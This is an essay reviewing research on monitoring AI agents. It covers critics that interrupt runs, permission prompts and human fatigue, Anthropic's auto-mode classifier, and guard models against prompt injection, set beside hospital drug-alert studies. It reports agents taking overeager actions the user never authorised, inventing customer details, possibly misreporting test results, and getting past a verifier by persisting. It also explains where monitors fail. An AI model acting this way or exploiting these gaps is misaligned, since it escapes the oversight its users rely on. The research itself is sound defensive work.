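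One intervention often led to the next. Qwen had the answer to a question about which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but the critic intervened and Qwen started a search. The critic then flagged the search too, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering. The same thing happened to MiniMax on a large scale, and the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. A larger step budget might have saved some of those runs, but the experiments did not include one.

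They recommend that a monitor never intervene in the first two steps, and estimate that this rule recovers two or three points. The rule suits short questions, which an agent can answer correctly right away, but it may not suit longer tasks. On ALFWorld, when the critic could intervene only after step 5, Qwen's gain disappeared. Its success rate was 5.8% with warnings, the same as without a critic, and 4.3% with rollbacks. The early interventions seem to have produced the gain.

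The best time to correct an agent may also depend on the agent. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), users revised their requests while agents were working on website tasks. Large models such as Claude Opus 4.5 did best when the change came late, because they could reuse the work they had already done, while smaller models did worse the later it came.

Agents also differed in their response to the same treatment. Before calibration, the critic intervened about as often with GLM (2.5 times per task) as with MiniMax (2.8 times). GLM's success rate on HotPotQA fell by three points or less, while MiniMax's fell by at least 26, so the number of interventions cannot explain the difference. Model size does not explain it either, since the small Qwen model held up far better than MiniMax. Vasudev and colleagues report a ratio of disruptions to recoveries of 7.3 to 1 for MiniMax, but their own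 counts of 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries give a ratio of about 1 to 1, so the success rates are more reliable evidence.

The wording of the warning had smaller and less consistent effects. Removing the text raised Qwen's score from 49.7% to 52.0% and lowered GLM's from 71.0% to 68.7%. A warning without text should be the same as no intervention, but Qwen still scored five points below its unaided result. Either the software changed something else in the run, or differences of this size are mostly noise.

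A longer message, intended to explain the problem in context, raised Qwen's score to 54.0% but cut MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. The published template for this message contains only the predicted probability of failure and an instruction to stop, think more carefully and try something different. Because the message doesn't identify an error, the experiment tested a more forceful warning rather than a better diagnosis, and MiniMax's lower score doesn't show that detailed feedback is harmful.

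### Evidence from other agents

These results are limited to a small critic, two simple interventions, and three agents that all ran in the same software framework. The researchers also trained critics with 14 billion parameters, but those predicted failure no better and were not used in the intervention experiments. The GAIA test used only 30 tasks, so it could detect only differences of about 12 points or more. No one seems to have directly replicated the results with stronger agents yet, although several groups have studied parts of the problem.

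The closest follow-up, *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), tested a slightly larger model, Qwen3-14B, on ALFWorld. Xiao, Wang and colleagues paused each run, copied it, and continued one copy with an intervention and the other without. Because the copies were identical up to that point and the model's choices contained no randomness, any difference in outcome came from the intervention. The main intervention was a refresh, in which the software checks the environment again and shows the agent the result.

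On 93 tasks that the agent would have completed, an immediate refresh reduced success by 6.5 points. On a separate set of 67 tasks, a refresh reduced success by 9.0 points, and a bare request to replan, much like the generic warning, reduced it by 14.9. The researchers made these interventions a quarter of the way through a run, so disruption can also occur after the first step or two.

They then gave some agents an outdated observation, so that there was a real error to correct. A refresh four actions later raised success by 13.4 points, while the request to replan raised it by only 1.5, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The request, which had done the most harm to healthy runs, also helped faulty runs the least. The refresh still raised success by 10.5 points when the software hid its result from the agent, so new information was not the only source of the benefit.

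Xiao and colleagues also trained a program to predict whether a refresh would help before triggering one. Over 300 test runs, it raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs that would have failed and disrupting two that would have succeeded. It did not intervene in any of the 75 error-free runs. A simpler program that only looked for signs of an error intervened about as often and raised the success rate by 2.0 points, but the difference between the two programs could be due to chance.

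Studies of robots point to the same conclusion. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for models that control robots. In the two main conditions with a capable robot, no monitor was demonstrably better than never intervening. The study also tuned eight combinations of monitor and intervention for the lowest cost, and five ended up with thresholds that raised no alarms on new data. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) kept the monitor fixed and changed the response. A scripted retreat of the robot arm raised success by 17.9 points, while pausing the arm changed it by less than two points. A planner that took over at every alarm lowered success by about 15 points, though this figure is rough because the records are incomplete.

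Stronger agents may need less correction. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites. The agents corrected 725 of them unaided, typically within two or three steps. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9%. As self-correction improves, a monitor has fewer failures to prevent and is more likely to disrupt a run that would have succeeded. But the study did not test any interventions, and its figures also show that waiting would leave nearly half of the errors uncorrected.

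Even more capable models can damage correct work when they are wrongly told that it is faulty. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested 14 recent models on tasks where the work was already correct and a later message blamed it for a problem. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%. The stronger models often did so after finding evidence that the work was correct. The accusations came from users, colleagues or files, not from a monitor, and the researchers ensured that the agent could not check them. The rates therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of a monitor's false positives, but they suggest that greater capability alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

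Mao and colleagues gave agents a standing instruction not to reverse verified work without new evidence that they could check in their own files. For GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 together, this cut the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. The researchers did not test true accusations, so the same instruction might make an agent resist a monitor that is right.

### Why Meta's messages did not backfire

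Meta's Wink also interrupted agents with text, but it brought small benefits. The most obvious difference is that Wink's messages gave specific guidance, while the critic's warning only predicted failure.

Experiments on other agents support this explanation. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, blocked tool calls in which a small agent had invented details that the user never gave, and changed only the message the agent received. The agent recovered in 37.0% of affected runs when the message named the invented detail, compared with 23.9% when it reported only that a hallucination had been blocked. The specific reminders that Luo and colleagues tested also helped a model smaller than any of Vasudev's agents, so an agent's small size does not rule out a benefit. However, nobody has compared the two kinds of message on Meta's agents.

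A second likely factor is how selectively each monitor intervened. Wink sent a message only when it found a specific misbehaviour, while Vasudev's critic intervened whenever it predicted a high probability of failure. In AgentTether, Zhao and colleagues average the warning scores over recent steps so that a single exploratory step does not trigger a message. The comparison with random triggering shows that poor selection can eliminate a critic's benefit, but no experiment has measured how much selectivity contributed to the difference between Meta's result and Vasudev's.

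Meta's agents, which ran on Claude models, may also handle interruptions better. The contrast between GLM and MiniMax shows that agents differ enough in this respect for it to matter, but applying this explanation to the Claude models is conjecture. It is also conjecture that interruptions do less harm in long coding sessions than in short questions because the agent has more time to recover.

Another difference is that Meta measured savings in cost and supervision, whereas Vasudev and colleagues checked whether the final answer was right. If a message led a coding agent to drop a correct fix and finish quickly with a wrong one, Meta's measures could show an improvement. Wink may therefore have disrupted some runs without anyone noticing.

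### Running a pilot first

Vasudev and colleagues advise developers to run a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching on an intervention. The tasks should come from the work the agent will do once deployed, and the agent should attempt each one with and without the intervention. The developer then estimates *p*, *r* and *d*, and switches the intervention on only if the failure rate exceeds the threshold by a safety margin.

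A pilot of this size can detect a large loss like MiniMax's, which would appear as about 13 extra failures in 50 tasks. It cannot confirm a gain of two or three points, and it estimates one of the two rates poorly when the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. For example, if an agent succeeds 90% of the time, a developer would have only five failures in 50 tasks from which to estimate recovery. If the software can save and copy a run, the developer can get more information from the same number of tasks by continuing each flagged run both ways, as Xiao and colleagues did.

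If disruptions are more frequent than recoveries, Vasudev and colleagues suggest leaving the agent alone, running the task more than once and choosing the best result. With a perfect judge, choosing between two finished runs would add 11.0 points for Qwen on HotPotQA, 6.7 for GLM and 11.0 for MiniMax, each more than the ideal critic would add. Real judges are less reliable, and when two runs of a task had different outcomes, the critic picked the successful one in seven of 11 cases for GLM and two of eight for Qwen.

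Choosing among finished runs works best when an external check, such as a set of software tests, can identify the right one. It takes at least twice as much computing as a single run, and the runs must not affect anything that matters until one is chosen. A coding agent can try two fixes in separate copies of a project, but an agent that makes payments cannot make two payments and then pick the better one.

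## Does it help to ask for verification?

When a flag is doubtful, asking for verification seems safer than sending a correction, because it does not assert that anything is wrong. Whether it helps depends mostly on whether the checker has evidence that the agent lacked or overlooked. A model that rereads its own reasoning usually has none, whereas a test result provides new evidence. A second reviewer needs to see more than the agent's account. Users know what they wanted, but people who approve dozens of prompts a day tend to stop reading them. In an Anthropic experiment, participants caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

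### Asking the model itself

The simplest request is "check your work". In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied "intrinsic self-correction", in which a model revises its first answer without outside feedback. On reasoning problems, the models struggled to correct themselves and sometimes did worse after the review.

Models probably struggle because a model that misread a problem sees the same text the second time, along with its own wrong answer, and has nothing to show it where the mistake is. The request itself probably causes the losses. People seldom ask "are you sure?" about an answer they believe, so a model may treat the question as evidence that it was wrong. As with other interventions, the more often a model is right, the more of these requests can only do harm.

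*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes the opposite position. Developers also now train many models to reason at length before answering, and some of these models recheck their steps unprompted. The computer-using agents that Duan and colleagues studied corrected about half of their errors unaided. But this doesn't show that asking helps, because a model that already checks its work may gain little from being asked to check it again.

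The agent experiments described earlier give little evidence that vague requests help, but none of them cleanly tests a neutral request. Vasudev's warning also predicted failure, and Mao's messages were accusations. Xiao's request to replan is the closest to a neutral "check your work". It harmed healthy runs and barely helped faulty ones, but the model had only 14 billion parameters. How the strongest reasoning models respond to a neutral request is still an open question.

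Asking a model to run a test differs from asking it to check its work because a test produces new information. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example believes that the build settings are causing the test to fail. If the monitor asks it to check its work, it will probably reread the settings and still believe this. The monitor can instead ask it to undo its change to the settings and rerun the test, which gives a result that doesn't depend on what the agent believes. If the test fails in the same way with and without the change, that is good evidence that the change didn't help.

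This fits Xiao's finding that showing an agent the real state of its environment helped faulty runs more than asking it to replan. Showing the state still disrupted some healthy runs, so a monitor needs a reason to request a check. The software should also read the test result directly, because an agent may misreport it. A test is useful only for the errors it can detect. For example, passing every test doesn't show that the agent has permission to use the production password.

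To check whether the user authorised an action, the monitor can tell the agent to quote the words in which the user gave permission. Ordinary software can then search for the quotation in the user's own messages. This rules out permission that the agent invented or that someone planted in a file.

Deciding whether the user's words cover the action still takes judgement. Under Anthropic's standard for auto mode's classifier, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "fix the failing test" does not authorise connecting to the production database.

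Most of the classifier's misses nevertheless involved this kind of judgement. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier would accept that as consent to a force-push, which can overwrite shared work. The classifier also treated a user's approval of one action as standing permission for similar ones. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt. A verification request might work better if it names the exact action and its worst likely effect, because the quoted words can then be checked against something specific.

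### Asking a second reviewer

A second model can repeat the first one's mistake if it reads the same material. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous action once in 1,000 steps and a reviewer misses one dangerous action in ten. If the errors are independent, one dangerous action in 10,000 steps gets through. But if the explanation that misled the agent also misleads the reviewer, the reviewer may catch hardly any of the dangerous actions.

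Anthropic gives auto mode's classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own prose because it could mislead the classifier. For example, the agent might write that an action is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier. The software also removes tool results because they can contain prompt injections.

Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs on its collection of overeager actions. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier less accurate. A version that saw only the tool calls let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. The classifier therefore needed the user's messages, which were evidence the agent had not written.

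If the agent cancels a computing job using a number the user never mentioned, a classifier that doesn't see tool results cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. It would need the tool results to check, but seeing them would expose it to any instructions hidden in them. A reviewer that sees only actions also cannot detect a bad intention behind harmless-looking ones, so Anthropic regards monitoring the agent's reasoning as a complement to reviewing its actions.

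The reviewer can also lose the user's messages when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions where a user's request would normally be, so everything it does can look authorised. Auto mode checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the original request is still available for comparison. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews its full list of actions before the results go back.

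Careful reasoning cannot make up for the missing evidence. Auto mode's classifier has two stages that read the same text. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err towards blocking. The second reasons at length about only the actions that the first flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

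The second stage removed about 95% of the false positives, but it also released some actions that the first stage had rightly stopped. Since it examines only flagged actions, it cannot catch any that the first stage missed. It may well still be worthwhile, because harmless actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones and a false positive interrupts useful work. How often it wrongly releases an action is also uncertain, because the test contained only 52 overeager actions and it released about five that the first stage had stopped.

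### Asking a person

Only the user can say for certain what they meant, and agents often ask without a monitor telling them to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

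Permission prompts leave less to the agent's judgement, since the software sends them by rule. Users accept nearly all of them. Anthropic's engineers earlier reported an approval rate of 93%, and the company's figure from August 2026 is 97%. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they do use their judgement when the question is about their own goals. But the comparison exaggerates their inattention to prompts, because most commands are harmless and a user may reject a plan just to get a better one.

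Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

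The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. The testers were also working on someone else's project, so developers protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells the tool and had decided to make auto mode the default.

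Tired people also added little as a second check in these results. Auto mode allowed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused only six of those, or about 5%. They refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, so they did worse on the commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

Anthropic also found a difference in real use: among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions.

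A short calculation shows why careful approval is hard to sustain. If a developer receives *n* prompts an hour and spends *t* seconds on each, the prompts take *n* × *t* / 60 minutes of every hour. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, and Anthropic elsewhere puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, or four hours in each of five working days. At 100 prompts a day, that makes 25 an hour. The reading times below are assumptions:

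| Prompts per hour | 5 seconds each | 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 minute per hour | 5 minutes per hour |
| 25 | 2 minutes per hour | 12.5 minutes per hour |
| 50 | 4 minutes per hour | 25 minutes per hour |

Five seconds is enough to recognise a familiar command but hardly enough to work out what an unfamiliar script would delete. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, then at 25 prompts an hour the developer sees a dangerous one every two weeks. Reading all 1,000 prompts properly takes more than eight hours for each dangerous command. The table also leaves out the time it takes to resume the interrupted work.

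Confirming prompts takes much less time if they are rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls by agents built on its models appeared irreversible. If a developer had to confirm a similar share of those 25 an hour, they would see about four prompts a week, and spending five minutes on each would take 20 minutes in total.

Many users have already cut down on prompts themselves, in riskier ways. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, so the prompts protect fewer sessions than their presence in the product suggests.

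Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of the agent's actions in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

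Both descriptions fit the numbers, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than nine turns in ten were still uninterrupted. The comparison is also partly between different people, since someone who completes 750 sessions within months of signing up may have been more confident from the start. Few of the interruptions seem to have been about danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A person who watches and interrupts could catch the stray edits in the running example, but is unlikely to stop a database command that takes a second to run.

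### What hospitals learned from computer alerts

Doctors have had to respond to computer prompts for far longer than programmers have. When a doctor prescribes a drug through a hospital's ordering system, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs and shows an alert if two of them interact dangerously. The alert can be a soft stop, which only warns the doctor, or a hard stop, which blocks the order.

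Doctors dismiss most soft alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review has not yet been peer-reviewed.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision, and estimates of the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Pharmaceutical Press describes an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts were clinically appropriate. Staff there overrode more than 90% of alerts, and in most cases they were right to. But dismissing so many irrelevant alerts also gets people into the habit of dismissing the important ones. The approval rate for permission prompts is ambiguous in the same way, since people may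 approve a request because it is appropriate or simply out of habit.

Alerts can be useful even when doctors dismiss most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of many kinds of alert, and 58 reported better prescribing. The more rigorous studies found a benefit less often. Eight of 13 randomised trials found one, compared with 50 of the other 56 studies, most of which compared prescribing before and after the alerts were introduced. Few studies of either kind measured what happened to patients.

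An obvious remedy for low response to an alert is to make it harder to dismiss. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues tested this on orders that combined the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that greatly increases the risk of bleeding. According to Penn Medicine, their alert, which they called a nearly hard stop, blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs, and the method of certifying was deliberately inconvenient.

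The trial ran at two academic hospitals in Philadelphia from August 2006 to February 2007. Strom's team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the new alert or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. The clinicians ordered one of the two drugs about 8,800 times, and 342 of those orders triggered an alert. The team counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

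| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

After adjustment, the odds that a clinician would reorder the drug were about an eighth of those under usual practice. But four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's research ethics board ended the trial early because of them.

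Accounts differ on how serious the delays were. Strom's team called them clinically important, and Penn Medicine said none of the four patients came to harm. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the alert "actually hurt people". The board had initially refused to approve the trial because its members thought the alert was so obviously effective that it would be unethical to leave other patients with the usual pharmacist check.

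Clinicians in the new group gave about 85 more desired responses than they would have at the control group's rate, so the alert caused roughly one dangerous delay for every 21 orders it changed. With only four delays, the true ratio could be quite different. The trial also cannot show whether the alert did more good than harm, because the main outcome was what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled.

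That outcome would also count it as a success if a doctor gave up on a drug that the patient urgently needed, as long as the order did not reappear within ten minutes. Some patients need both drugs, including some with HIV, and about 300 a year received both at the Penn hospitals. The researchers discovered the harm only because they were also watching for unintended consequences. Anyone who judges an approval system by how many actions people refuse could overlook the same kind of harm. The ten-minute limit may also have made the usual practice look worse than it was, because a pharmacist who phoned after half an hour could still prevent the combination, but too late to be counted.

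*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents an action or lets it proceed only after a third party overrides the block. Strom's version was less strict, since the clinicians in Philadelphia could release their own orders, but four patients still waited too long.

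Powers and colleagues reviewed studies of such alerts and concluded that hard stops have an important role, but that their possible harms should be carefully assessed and users should be involved in their design. According to TechTarget, the review mentions one hospital system whose clinicians accepted its hard stops well, probably because the stops were so rare. This agrees with the calculation for permission prompts, but it is a single study and the link to frequency is an interpretation.

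### From doctors to agents

These findings apply most directly to the developer who answers permission prompts. Like the doctors, developers are busy experts who see mostly harmless requests and let the great majority through. Strom's result suggests that developers would refuse more often if approving a prompt took effort, and that some of those refusals would be wrong. In software, a wrong refusal usually only wastes time, but it can do more damage if it delays an urgent repair or leaves a database migration half finished.

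The findings apply less well when the monitor questions the agent itself. Doctors tend to ignore alerts, so designers have tried to make the alerts more forceful. Agents ignore messages too, but they also abandon correct work when told it is wrong. A more forceful message could make them do this more often, as it seemed to for MiniMax in Vasudev's experiment.

A doctor who overrides an alert has often examined the patient and may have information that the software lacks. An agent has little information beyond its context, which the monitor can usually read too, so its unsupported assurance that an action is safe is a weaker reason to proceed than a doctor's.

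Deliberate inconvenience would probably not work on an agent either. A tedious form makes a doctor consider whether the order is worth the trouble, but a language model can fill in any number of forms in seconds, with a plausible justification in each. A monitor would slow an agent down by requiring something the agent cannot produce by writing, such as a passing test that the software runs itself or an approval that only the user can give.

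## Should a blocked action end the run or come back with an explanation?

After refusing an action, a monitor can end the run, or it can give the agent a reason and let it continue. In tests with planted instructions, agents that received a reason finished many more of their users' tasks than agents whose runs ended, and attacks succeeded only slightly more often. Explanations helped much less when the monitor missed most of the dangerous actions, or when the agent could rarely do the task properly anyway.

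### The same guard with two responses

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared the two responses using the same guard model, a monitor that checks each tool call before the software runs it. The 7-billion-parameter guard takes the user's request, the run so far and the proposed call as input. It outputs a short analysis, followed by whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to a planted instruction, and a rating of the call as safe, doubtful or unsafe.

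In one setup, the software adds the guard's analysis and verdicts to the agent's context, and the agent plans again. In the other, the guard works inside LlamaFirewall, an open-source security system that ends the run as soon as it detects a problem.

The agents ran on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B and worked through two sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, office work and workplace chat, with instructions planted in the material the agent reads. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten fields, including finance and medicine. Its planted instructions appear either in the user's request ("direct") or in tool results ("indirect").

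| Test and agent | Attacks succeeding: abort | Attacks succeeding: feedback | User tasks done: no guard | User tasks done: abort | User tasks done: feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 1.0% | 1.2% | 26.9% | 20.8% | 42.8% |
| ASB direct, GPT-4o | 5.5% | 6.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% | 18.9% |
| ASB indirect, GPT-4o | 5.5% | 6.2% | 48.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen | 1.1% | 1.8% | 42.6% | 36.5% | 42.7% |
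| ASB direct, Qwen | 5.8% | 7.3% | 18.8% | 4.0% | 30.0% |
| ASB indirect, Qwen | 6.5% | 7.0% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 58.1% |

Averaged over the six rows, 69.6% of attacks succeeded without a guard, 4.2% with aborts and 5.0% with feedback. Agents completed 33.5% of user tasks without a guard, 26.8% with aborts and 40.3% with feedback. Replacing aborts with feedback therefore raised task completion by more than 13 percentage points and attack success by less than one.

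Mou and colleagues claim that feedback reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average. That figure matches the average fall in percentage points, and the relative reduction is larger, about 93%. They also claim that feedback improved task completion by about 10%, but the average gain across the six rows is just under seven points.

Agents with feedback even did better than agents with no guard, probably because an agent that follows planted instructions wastes steps on them. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o averaged 6.4 steps per task without the guard and 3.8 with it.

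The comparison with aborts is imperfect because LlamaFirewall also screened incoming text with a separate filter, which may have ended some runs that the shared guard would have let continue.

Feedback had no advantage when the user's own request was malicious. On AgentHarm, a set of such requests, GPT-4o's average score for carrying out the harm was 23.5 without a guard, 4.3 with aborts and 6.0 with feedback. If the guard has correctly judged a request to be malicious, ending the run loses no legitimate work.

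### How much the reasons matter

In another test, the agent received only the guard's safety rating, without the analysis. For Qwen on ASB's indirect attacks, the attack success rate rose from 7.0% to 26.0%. Completed tasks fell from 58.1% to 52.5%, nearly the same as without a guard. The analysis therefore accounted for nearly all the gain in completed tasks and about a quarter of the reduction in successful attacks.

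The guard checks every call whether or not it gives a reason, but it sometimes misses an unsafe one, which is presumably why a reason makes the agent safer. An agent told only that a call was unsafe may try the planted task again with a different call, while one told that the instruction came from an attacker can drop the task altogether. This fits Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's finding that agents recovered more often when a refusal named the detail they had invented.

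Explaining each block does not make up for a guard that blocks too much. Mou and colleagues also ran the feedback system with ShieldAgent-THU, a guard model from another group. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o then completed 24.9% of user tasks and Qwen 26.4%, both lower than with no guard. ShieldAgent-THU's scores on recorded AgentDojo runs imply that it flagged about 54% of the harmless steps, compared with 7% for Mou's guard. An agent may need only a retry to recover from a single false positive, but it will often fail to finish if it has to rethink about half of its harmless steps.

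Feedback also takes up space in the context. On AgentDojo, it increased the number of tokens the agent read by 36% for GPT-4o and 89% for Qwen, even though the runs were shorter.

### Revising a plan instead of refusing it

A guard that can only allow or block has no good response to a legitimate task with a planted instruction inside it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, therefore trained a guard to choose between "proceed", "update" and "refuse". Their system, called TRIAD, handles each decision differently:

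- On "proceed", the software runs the call.
- On "update", it holds the call and shows the agent an analysis of what the user wanted, what the plan would do and where the two differ. The agent writes a new plan, and the guard checks it again. After three updates without approval, the run ends and the last plan is never carried out.
- On "refuse", the agent writes the user a refusal and the run ends.

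TRIAD returns an explanation when part of the task is worth saving and ends the run when the whole request is harmful.

Sun and colleagues tested TRIAD on ASB with four agents, built on Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1. On average, it reduced successful attacks from 74.5% to 10.4% and raised completed user tasks from 28.5% to 68.6%. Agents that resist attacks well gain less. Under indirect attacks, GPT-5.1 completed 70.4% of its tasks without a guard and 72.8% with TRIAD, though successful attacks fell from 27.4% to 11.4%.

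Offering the guard an "update" option was not enough without training. The guard is a 9-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained on analyses written by GPT-5.4. Before training, only 5.5% of attacks succeeded, but the agents completed just 26.4% of their tasks, slightly fewer than with no guard. The untrained guard chose "refuse" too often, and the agents refused in 57% of cases, compared with 20% after training. Training made the system far more useful, but it also nearly doubled the share of attacks that succeeded.

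Sun and colleagues also tested ToolSafe, and their results conflict with those of its developers, Mou and colleagues. ToolSafe reduced the share of tasks Gemini-2.5-Pro completed under indirect attacks from 36.4% to 10.2% in Sun's tests, but it increased task completion for both agents in Mou's.

The two teams used different agents and attack texts, and Sun's agents had at most five steps per task. The feedback may have differed too. Sun and colleagues describe ToolSafe's feedback as a generic hint to try safer calls, while Mou and colleagues say it passes on the guard's full analysis. If Sun's test used only the hint, it left out the part that produced most of the gain in completed work. Each team also compared its own system with a rival's, so an independent test would be more convincing than either.

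### When the guard misses the danger

The agent can receive an explanation only if the guard notices a problem. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested this on ordinary desktop tasks with no attacker. They chose tasks that their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already complete, then changed the computer's state so that a convenient shortcut would do damage, though every task could still be done safely. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history the user needs.

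The guard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, gave a short reason with each block. The agent could retry twice, and the run ended if the guard rejected the third proposal.

| Outcome of the 45 tasks | No guard | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed with damage | 17 | 15 |
| Ended after three rejections | – | 2 |

The guard made one damaging run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that would have finished safely. These numbers are too small to show whether it did more good than harm.

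The low number of rescues is weak evidence about explanations, because the guard often failed to recognise the danger. It classified about 80% of 324 separate actions correctly, but only half of the 58 that came from these modified tasks. When the user has asked to delete browser history, doing so looks like progress, and the guard has to notice that too much is selected. Ending the run at the first flag would have lost the one rescued run, and it could have prevented damage in the other 15 only if the guard had flagged something in them.

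### When the agent rarely follows the rules

The most pessimistic results come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations from τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. In a third of the runs, the agent acted without a check. In the others, the same model took turns as planner, actor and verifier. This system is also called TRIAD, but it is unrelated to Sun's. A second version of the system added the company's rules to the verifier's instructions.

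When the verifier rejects an action, the actor receives the criticism and tries again, with up to three proposals per turn. If the verifier rejects all three, the software carries out the last one anyway. Sah and colleagues chose this rule to avoid endless loops and let the conversation continue, and they still counted any resulting violation against the run. The rule is reasonable in an experiment, but in a deployed system an agent could get past any block by persisting.

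They report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but the agents still completed at most 5.3% of tasks without a violation. Most completed tasks involved breaking a rule.

The agents did poorly even without the verifier, completing between 0% and 2.6% of tasks within the rules, so the verifier did not cause this poor result. It raised GLM-4-9B's share on airline tasks from 0.7% to 5.3%, but overall the explanations did little to help these weak agents.

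The verifier was also poorly suited to catching the most common violation, which was using invented details such as customer or order numbers. GPT-OSS-20B did this in 93.7% of its retail runs. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share identifying information, so the agent looked up a made-up name and postcode, which the simulated database accepted. In runs with a verifier, it was instructed to approve every such lookup.

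The 94% interception rate therefore can't include all the invented details. In the 345 retail runs where GPT-OSS-20B's verifier had the written rules, Sah and colleagues recorded only 157 interventions. They propose having ordinary software check whether each identifier appeared earlier in the conversation, which would be more reliable than asking a model.

They also report that recovery rates after a block ranged from 21% to nearly zero. An agent recovered if it completed the task after at least one intervention, even if it broke a rule in doing so. The near-zero figure comes from only three safety rejections in retail, none of which led to success.

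Comparing all 1,980 runs with a verifier is more informative. Agents completed 18.7% of the tasks in which the verifier rejected an action and nothing else went wrong, compared with 21.3% of those with neither a rejection nor a tool error. The two groups may have had tasks of different difficulty, so this does not measure the effect of a rejection, but the small difference gives no sign that rejections were ruining otherwise good runs.

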